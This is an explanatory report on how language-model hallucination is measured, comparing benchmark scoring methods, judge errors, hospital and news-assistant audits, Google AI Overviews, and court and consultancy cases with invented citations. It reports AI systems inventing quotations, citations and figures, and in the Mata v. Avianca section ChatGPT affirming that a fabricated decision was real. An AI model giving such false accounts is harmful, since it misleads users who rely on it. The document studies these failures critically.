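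These figures are compatible because the researchers counted different things. OpenAI counted individual false claims. Vectara and the FACTS researchers gave one verdict per response, however many claims it contained. Jackson and colleagues divided the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, which leaves out the questions it got right. Question difficulty also matters, as the high rates on HalluHard's deliberately hard questions showed.

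### Short questions with no source

AA-Omniscience tests parametric memory with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative publications. They then removed ambiguous questions and used other models' results to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model gets no documents or tools. Its prompt includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but no numerical penalty of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose.

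A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each response with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

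net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not what share of the model's answers are wrong.

### The arithmetic with 100 questions

Suppose we ask two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 55 right, gets 40 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 45 right, gets 5 wrong, and abstains on 50.

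| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 45% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 40/95 = 42% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses | 40/45 = 89% | 5/55 = 9% |
| Net score | 15 | 40 |

Model A has higher accuracy than Model B but does worse on every other measure. The net score subtracts a full point for each wrong answer, but a much smaller penalty would also put B ahead. With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, A scores 55 − 40k and B scores 45 − 5k, so B leads whenever k is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

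Only 42% of Model A's answers are false, but a reader could take its hallucination rate of 89% to mean that far more of them are. The measure can be even more misleading for a very good model. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never abstained, would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though it gave as many wrong answers as Model B, whose rate is 9%.

The same conversion applies to GPT-5's 81%. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, which is about half of all the questions.

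Current models show the same reversal as A and B. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it must have got 22% of the questions wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which, with its net score, implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it can't have got more than about 48% right.

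These scores are a large improvement. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude Opus 4.1, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The rise from 4.8 to 54 understates the progress, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private, and scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. The questions are mostly about English-speaking countries, though, and because GPT-5 helped write them, they could favour related models.

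### Answers about a supplied document

FACTS Grounding measures faithfulness. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test with 1,719 examples from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Version 2 uses the same prompts with new judges. The prompt writers avoided tasks that need mathematics, so the test does little to measure the calculation errors that were common in summaries of basketball and sleep data.

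Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response. It passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The judges also fail responses that are too vague to help. If a user asks why revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may be perfectly faithful to the financial report, but it gives no reason and so fails. The final score is

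score = adequate, fully supported responses / all responses

averaged over the two judges. One unsupported claim does as much damage as ten, so a long response has more chances to fail.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini came last of 15 models with 29.3%. Subtracting a score from 100 gives the model's failure rate, which includes vague answers as well as hallucinations.

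Changing the judges can shift the scores a great deal. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects developers' self-reported scores, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from when the earlier judges were in use, nearly 14 points above the later result. The preview and the final model may differ slightly, but the prompts were the same.

### Summaries of articles

Vectara has each model summarise 7,731 articles, from news stories to a technical manual for a computer chip. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, to avoid inference, and to keep the summary within a fifth of the original length. HHEM, a detection model that Vectara developed, then compares each summary with its article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and

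hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles summarised

Refusals don't affect this rate. Vectara reports them separately, and its main ranking left out models that summarised fewer than 95% of the articles. Unlike the FACTS judges, HHEM does not fail a summary for being vague.

When Vectara introduced these articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles. In the August 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which used the previous set of 1,000 articles, the best models were below 1%. Vectara replaced that set partly because the top models had become hard to tell apart.

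Rates from the two sets are therefore not comparable, and an increase in a model's rate from 1% to 10% does not mean the model got worse. Vectara keeps the articles private, which prevents developers from training on them but makes the results harder to check. It sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Scores with and without sources

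The FACTS researchers also gave the same 15 models a memory test, a search test and a test with images. The memory test has 2,104 questions. All the answers are in Wikipedia, but five open-weight models failed every question. The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses for seven of the models.

| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document |
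|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

The tasks differ between columns, so a row does not show how much a source helped. But the ranking of the models changes a lot from column to column. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about half as many questions from memory as o3, but was nearly twice as likely to pass the document test. GPT-5 mini correctly answered only 16% from memory, but scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both could search.

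Across all 15 models, the correlation between the memory and document scores is 0.33. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Part of the mismatch comes from cautious models, because accuracy counts a declined question as a failure. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the memory questions and got half of the rest right. Counting only the questions that each model attempted raises the correlation to 0.45, which still isn't clearly different from zero. A buyer who needs faithful summaries would learn little from a test of general knowledge.

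The FACTS results do not include models from late 2026. Dilmegani's test of missing figures allows a rough comparison within one model family. Claude Fable 5 invented none of the missing figures, but when its successor, Fable 5.1, failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The tasks were very different, since Fable 5 worked as an agent in Dilmegani's test. Still, a model that rarely invents facts when given a document can do so much more often without one.

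### Whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful

Vectara's results suggest that models which reason before answering write less faithful summaries. The reasoning models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%, while a small model built for speed had the lowest rate. A reasoning model may draw conclusions that the article doesn't state, which the prompt forbids. It may also write longer summaries, with more claims to get wrong.

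Other results favor reasoning models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) presents a leaderboard whose judge is given examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses. Three reasoning models had the lowest hallucination rates on the poster: Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 (9.8%). GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, had 15.9%, and Qwen2.5 72B had 20.7%.

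Reasoning models scored both high and low on FACTS Grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did well, but o3 and o4-mini scored lower than GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning OpenAI model. When set to reason at length, o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on Vectara's old articles and 12.5% with FaithJudge. These two tests used different texts, tasks and judges, but they show that a model can have a nearly perfect score on one leaderboard and an ordinary score on another.

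None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and training. A proper test would give one model the same articles with reasoning on and off, and control for the length of the summaries. Without such a test, there is no good reason to assume that reasoning generally harms or improves faithfulness.

### How often the judges are wrong

Grading AA-Omniscience is fairly easy because the judge only compares a short answer with a reference. Even so, the judge's instructions are inconsistent. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is "28 million". In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved grading to a newer model, and most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point. The index combines several tests, so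 readers can't tell from those scores how much hallucination rates changed.

Judging a long response against a document is much harder. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Human raters had found 252 of them (79%) fully supported, so a judge that passed every response would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%.

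The researchers had a sound reason to choose them anyway. They used a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported responses. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100, while one that passed everything would score 44. The published figures also make it possible to work out what each judge got wrong:

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, out of 68 | Supported responses wrongly failed, out of 252 |
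|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini missed about half of the faulty responses. People considered more than half of the responses that each judge failed to be fine. These mistakes partly cancel out in the total score. The two judges' average score was 70%, while people scored the same responses at 79%. The leaderboard gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini is too large to dismiss as judging error, but small gaps between neighbouring models mean very little.

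Models also tend to favour their own output, so the researchers used judges from two companies. The top four places still went to Gemini models and GPT-5. That may reflect real ability, since o3 and GPT-4.1 are also OpenAI models and did badly under the same judges. A third judge from an unrelated company would help settle whether it does.

HHEM has a different weakness in that it may miss hallucinations. It flagged fewer than 1% of the best models' summaries of Vectara's old articles, so it can't have raised many false alarms there, but that low rate doesn't show how many hallucinations it missed. Automatic detectors can miss many, and even the best were right only about half the time on a set of difficult summaries that people had labelled by hand.

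Checking one sentence at a time gives better agreement. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the automatic judges' verdicts. The judges disagreed with the annotator on about 10 to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and dataset. Qwen3-32B disagreed least, on 10 to 14% of sentences, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed most. Because there was only one annotator, some of the disagreement may be the annotator's error.

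An error rate of 10% may sound acceptable, but it is a serious problem when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a share ε of summaries, whether or not they are faithful. If the true hallucination rate is p, the measured rate will be

ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

With a judge error rate (ε) of 10%, a true invention rate of 3% is measured as 12.4%, and a true rate of 13% as 20.4%. The better model still ranks first, but its measured rate is about four times its true value, and the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 8. The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes mistakes equally often for every model. A judge that mistakes paraphrase for invention would penalise a model that rewrites more freely.

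Human labels can also be wrong, so when a judge and a benchmark disagree, the error is sometimes in the benchmark. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models found likely errors in benchmark labels, and results changed substantially after people relabeled the data.

### Errors that the scores leave out

A summary of a drug trial that reports the benefits accurately but omits the side effects contains no unsupported claim, so HHEM should not flag it. The FACTS judges would probably pass it too, unless the user had asked about side effects, because their check for vague answers catches only responses that avoid the request.

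Omissions can be measured if people first list the facts that an answer must contain, as the FACTS researchers did for questions about images. For a picture of a Mexican locomotive, the essential facts were its name and the year of its introduction, 1949. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 covered the essential facts in 59.9% and avoided contradictions in 64.7%. Which of the two ranked higher on a leaderboard would therefore depend on whether it counted only omissions or only contradictions. Writing such lists for thousands of long documents would take a lot of expert work, which may be why summarisation leaderboards rarely use them.

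Misleading emphasis is harder still to score. A financial summary might get every figure right but open with a one-off gain and mention falling sales only in its last line. People would disagree about whether that is misleading, and a judge that checks each claim separately can't detect it. These tests also give all errors the same weight, so a patient's summary fails for a wrong middle initial just as it would for a wrong dose.

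Tests of faithfulness also treat the source as correct, so a summary passes even if it repeats a wrong dose from a discharge letter. AA-Omniscience instead tests whether answers are factually correct by comparing them with reference answers, so if a reference answer is wrong, a correct response would be counted as a hallucination.

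## Audits and incident records of systems in use

Benchmark designers choose their documents, so they know that each one is complete and readable. Tools in use may work from messier material, such as hospital charts or news archives. When such a tool gets a specific fact wrong, it may have had no access to the record, it may have had access but never put the relevant part into the model's context, or the model may have misread the record. Auditors check a sample of a tool's output and report an error rate, but they often can't tell these causes apart. Incident records, such as court rulings on invented citations, describe single failures and don't show how often failures happen.

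### A chart summary tool in seven hospitals

Epic sells patient-record software to hospitals. Its IP Insights tool uses generative AI to summarise a patient's chart. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated the tool across a seven-hospital health system and published the results as a preprint in 2026. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

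The researchers built an automated detector that splits a summary into single statements, such as one diagnosis or one dose, and flags those it classifies as hallucinated. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, which contained 295 statements. Its labels matched those of physicians on 96.95% of these statements. On the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary.

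The detector's labels differed from the physicians' on nine statements, or about 3%. If its error rate is 3% for both correct and faulty statements, the formula for imperfect judges gives a true rate of faulty statements of about 9%. Five summaries are too few to measure the detector's accuracy well, and an error rate of 6% would lower the estimate to about 7%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but there seem to be several faulty statements per summary. Yesil Science calls the flagged statements "fabricated", but the count doesn't show that the model invented them. A statement could also be wrong because the model took a real value from the wrong date or confused two drugs.

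On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's notes. Doctors and nurses often copy text from one day's note into the next, so a well-chosen selection of that size could still hold most of what matters. The percentage doesn't show whether the tool chose well. Unread notes lead most directly to omissions, but they can also lead to inventions, since models often guess when the context is on the right subject but lacks the answer.

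Technical limits can force a tool to leave notes out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego Health, which ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The tool drew on only three kinds of note, and the notes and summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, which is less than a 13,000-token plain-text log of one basketball game.

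Bodanki and colleagues also compared the two versions in 385 cases where the tool had regenerated a summary. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some of the differences may be harmless choices about what to mention, but a doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next contains the same facts.

In a survey of clinicians, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science presents the second figure as a sign of distrust. But the average summary had about seven flagged statements, so it seems more worrying that nearly half the clinicians were comfortable checking so little.

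### Notes from a single consultation

Error rates were much lower when the model had only one conversation to summarise. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two comparing each sentence with the transcript and a senior clinician settling any disagreement.

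The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They counted any statement that the transcript did not support, so the study measures faithfulness. They classed 84 of the 191 as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Major hallucinations were most common in the note's plan section.

The doctors also looked for relevant things said in the consultation that the note left out. They found 1,712 such omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. Only one omission in six was major, compared with nearly half of the hallucinations, but omissions were much more common overall. The notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a hospital that checked only for invented content would miss most of the major errors.

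Changing the prompt clearly reduced omissions. An early prompt included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. A later one dropped the warning, described each section of the note in detail, asked for all important negative findings, and let the model write "unknown" for the status of a medical problem. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across the 25 consultations, and minor ones from 114 to 74. Major hallucinations fell from four to one. Asgari and colleagues report this as a 75% reduction, but a difference of three could easily be chance. They also refined and tested the prompts on the same 25 transcripts, so the gains might be smaller on new consultations.

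The notes got much worse after another change, which had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. Compared with the early prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, minor ones from 5 to 29, and major omissions from 24 to 47. Errors also increased in the experiment with sleep data when a model had to rewrite correct figures before the final message. Splitting a task into steps seems to help when a program does the first step, but it can do harm when the model does that step.

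This one set-up accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations, so the overall rate of 1.47% depends a good deal on which set-ups the researchers tried. A hospital using the best of them should expect a lower rate, though the background noise, interruptions and bad microphones in real consultations could raise it. The researchers work for Tortus, a company that sells note-writing software.

### Rates per statement, sentence and summary

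The gap between the two studies' rates, 12% and 1.5%, is more likely to come from their source material than from their units. A model can read a consultation transcript in full, whereas a chart contains notes by many people over many days, most of which Epic's tool did not use. The checkers also differed, since doctors read every sentence in one study and a program did most of the checking in the other. Counting both studies by sentence would widen the gap, because a sentence usually contains more than one fact and counts as hallucinated if any of them lacks support. If each sentence held three facts, and each fact had an independent 11.79% chance of being wrong, about 31% of sentences would contain an error.

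Errors look far more common when they are counted by summary rather than by sentence. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. By coincidence, the 191 faulty sentences in the Asgari study could also have affected up to 42% of its 450 notes, if no note had more than one. A company could still advertise such notes as 98.5% accurate by counting sentences.

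The emergency study counted misreadings of the record separately from added information, two kinds of error that most audits combine. GPT-4 misread the record in 10% of the summaries, added information in 42%, and left out something clinically relevant in 47%. Only a third of the summaries were free of all three kinds of error. Most of the errors were minor, with an average score for potential harm of 0.57 out of 7. Only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

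*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* sorts errors by cause in more detail. It covers an assistant that gave advice based on clinicians' notes in African primary care. Reviewers found hallucinated content, which included fabricated and clinically inaccurate information, in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 cases the assistant misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it interpreted "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. Qwen may have made the same kind of mistake with the initials of basketball players. Writing the words in full would prevent this kind of mistake.

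Eight other responses contradicted the clinician's note. One patient's note did not mention hydration, and the assistant filled the gap with the normal finding, reporting no signs of dehydration. In another eight, the assistant misjudged a measurement. For example, it read a blood oxygen level of 95% correctly but flagged it as abnormal, without taking into account that this level is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers had not explained the remaining 20 errors well enough for anyone to classify them.

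### Comparing AI drafts with doctors' own

A hospital deciding whether to use a language model to write clinical notes needs to know how many errors its doctors make without it. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that clinical notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The model-written notes in their study averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. This suggests the model did no worse than people, but researchers who count errors differently can get very different numbers from the same notes.

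Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of an Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health. Either the tool or a physician drafted the summaries of the hospital stay. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones. The lighter editing is therefore more likely to reflect automation bias, here the tendency to overlook mistakes in polished text, than good AI drafts.

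Audits that rely on doctors to report errors as they work can miss invented facts, because doctors can only report the errors they notice. A plausible invention is easier to miss than a wrong dose for a patient they have just treated. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study in which physicians used AI-generated text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, and missing details remained the main concern.

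### Assistants that answer questions about the news

News is a harder test of retrieval than a hospital chart in one respect, because a correct record can become wrong overnight. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant, in 14 languages. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 responses.

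They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses. This figure is easy to mistake for an error rate, but it combines several kinds of problem:

| Significant issue | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Sourcing, including claims that the cited source does not support and answers with no source | 31% |
| Accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations | 20% |
| Too little context for a non-expert to understand the answer | 14% |
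| Any of these, or problems with opinion and editorialising | 45% |

An assistant can be much worse than others at showing where its statements came from and still be about as accurate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, three times ChatGPT's rate and nearly five times that of Copilot and Perplexity. But all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22% of their responses.

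We can infer from some of the examples where the failure occurred. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. It cited a page on Yle's site for this claim. For its next statement, about Francis's election in 2013, it cited a Wikipedia page about Yle, which did not contain the claim. ChatGPT had probably not found or not read the reports of Leo's election. Copilot made the same error while citing a Wikipedia page about Francis, and its answer also gave the date of his death. The record of his death seems to have been in Copilot's context, but it still repeated the outdated fact from memory.

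In another case, Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The answer may have been faithful to the article, but the article was badly out of date. A search that ranks pages by similarity to the question can easily return an old one. The assistants also struggled with the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, for which several figures had each been correct for a time.

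Some answers also misstate the sources they cite. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's second term as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. ChatGPT placed the start of a police investigation after a man's release from prison, although the BBC article it cited made clear that the investigation had begun during his appeal.

### Quotations with changed wording

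Direct quotations are a strict test of copying, because any change of wording is an error. Of the 1,053 responses that contained a quotation, 12% had significant problems with it. The rate was 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often, and 20% for Gemini.

When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". In the BBC article it cited, she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity kept the amount but reworded the rest, so a program that checked only the numbers would have missed the change. Two other quotations in the same answer, from the union and the city council, appear in none of the cited articles and seem to be invented.

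In an answer to Radio-Canada, ChatGPT attributed the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. Trudeau had called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had shortened this to a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT probably combined the two. If so, the error began in its sources. When a summary is based on other summaries, small changes can add up to a misquotation.

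### What the news audit can compare

The BBC had run a similar test on responses from December 2024. The share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the BBC's second round. With 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second, this drop is too large to be chance alone, but the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be due to chance. The improvement was probably larger than the figures show, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones.

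The audit didn't test the assistants with search switched off, so it can't show whether the sources helped. It also didn't rate journalists' articles by the same criteria, so it can't show how often journalists make similar mistakes. The request to use one broadcaster's reporting may have caused some of the sourcing problems, since an assistant that finds nothing suitable there has to ignore the request, decline to answer, or claim more than a source supports. The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions (including extra ones that broadcasters added), or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

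These figures describe models from the first half of 2025. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing them at a United Nations event, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported. The newest assistants may do much better, but the audit doesn't cover them.

### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results and cite web pages. More than 2 billion people see them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 to find out how well the cited pages support the answers. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them, including 64.7% of the questions and 9.5% of the other searches.

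The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The table gives the model's verdicts, with an example of each.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in less specific terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
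| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, though one page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the page describes a flyby |
| Not in the cited pages | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, after rounding, or about one claim in nine. The average overview made 13 claims, of which one or two lacked proper support. Xu and colleagues call the largest group "omitted", meaning that the claim does not appear on the page. In the medical studies, by contrast, an omission is something in the record that the summary leaves out.

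Only the contradicted claims, 2.7% of the total, look like misreadings. For the missing ones, the model may have supplied the detail from parametric memory or taken it from a page it did not cite. The researchers also did not collect text from social media sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which account for about one in seven of the cited links, so a claim supported by a video still counted as unsupported. The 7.0% figure may therefore be too high.

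Other choices make the total of unsupported claims too low. One page gave 10:30 p.m. as the end of the Oscars in 2025, and the overview used that time for 2026. The checker accepted the claim as supported in less specific terms, but a time from 2025 doesn't support a claim about 2026. If every claim in that category were counted as unsupported, the unsupported share would be 15.4%.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and after resolving disagreements with each other, they agreed with 98. In the other two, Grok's verdict was too generous. That is good agreement for an automatic judge, but the two people saw the same collected text that Grok was given, so they could not detect support on pages the researchers had left out.

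Better sources would probably not solve the problem, because an overview can misstate even a careful article. The pages the overviews cited came from more credible sites, on average, than the ordinary results for the same searches. But a site's credibility had almost no correlation with how well its pages supported the overviews' claims (r ≈ 0.045).

### Unsupported and false

Xu and colleagues measured whether sources support claims, so their results do not mean that one claim in nine is false. A claim may be true even if its source doesn't support it. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even if none of the cited pages mentions it. A page may also be wrong, in which case a claim it contradicts may be true.

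A study by Oumi, an AI company, measured how often Google's AI Overviews were correct and how often the linked pages supported them, using searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Search Engine Land reports that the overviews answered 85% of 4,326 questions correctly in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, with Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period, which made the answers harder to check.

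Oumi also broke down 4,876 claims from overviews that used Gemini 3:

| | Supported by the cited pages | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| In overviews with the correct answer | 63% | 29% |
| In overviews with a wrong answer | 4% | 4% |

Nearly nine in ten of the unsupported claims appeared in overviews that answered the question correctly. Oumi calls all of them hallucinations, which is reasonable for faithfulness but misleading for factuality. A correct overview can still include a false detail, though, so we can't assume that all of the 29% were true. Half of the claims in the wrong answers were supported, either because the page was wrong or because the model used a true statement that didn't answer the question.

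According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been right. Such errors would affect the accuracy figures more than the support figures, because Oumi measured support against the linked pages.

The unsupported share is three times as high in Oumi's study as in Xu and colleagues' study. This may be partly because SimpleQA covers obscure facts, while many recent pages cover the subjects of trending searches, which should make sources for claims about them easier to find. The two checkers may also differ in strictness. Neither figure is a general error rate for Google's overviews.

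### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced the largest collection of documented incidents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The resulting brief cited several decisions that did not exist. When the lawyer asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. That version of ChatGPT had no access to case law, so it had no record to check when it invented the decision or when it confirmed it.

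A later case involved tools that did have access to legal sources. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, in California in 2025, lawyers used two legal research products and Google Gemini to prepare a brief. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. The order penalising the lawyers doesn't identify which tool produced which citation. The source records may have been missing, unused or misinterpreted, and the lawyers may have introduced some errors themselves. Experiments on legal research tools had already shown that many errors remain even with retrieval.

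Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with hallucinated material. It contained several hundred decisions by the end of 2025. The database distinguishes between invented authorities, false quotations, and real decisions that a filing misrepresents. It covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

We can't calculate an error rate from the several hundred recorded incidents because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. A rising count also doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. If ten times as many people used AI for their filings and the error rate halved, the number of faulty filings would rise fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers also check citations more carefully now that they know about the problem, so they catch cases they would once have missed.

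The database also over-represents invented decisions, because they are easier to expose than real ones that don't support the argument. Lawyers may disagree about what a real decision means. Incident records therefore overstate the share of errors in which the cited source doesn't exist. Audits of tools with retrieval find relatively more errors in which a real source doesn't support the claim.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

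In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report of more than 200 pages to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist, some under the names of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

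Deloitte issued a corrected version that removed the quotation and the false references. In it, the firm disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

No record of the invented works could have existed, but the court judgment was real and public. A tool with the judgment's text in its context could still have misquoted it, as Perplexity did with the union leader, but Deloitte has not published enough about its process to establish whether the tool had the text. Rudge knew the field and recognised that his colleagues had not written the invented works. A reader from outside the field would have had less reason to doubt them, and the department had already published the report.

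### A percentage from a paper without one

An AI summary of a researcher's qualitative paper on poetry reported a 27% gain in memory. Qualitative researchers work with material such as interviews and close descriptions, so the summary misrepresented the kind of study the paper reported.

The number alone isn't enough to tell whether the model had the paper's text. If it had only the title or a short description, it lacked the record and produced what summaries of memory research usually contain. If it had the full text, it added a measurement that wasn't in the source. Structured data would not have helped by itself, because a table of the paper's results would have had no percentage to copy, and the model would still have needed to leave the figure out. A reader who has the paper can check by searching the text for "27".
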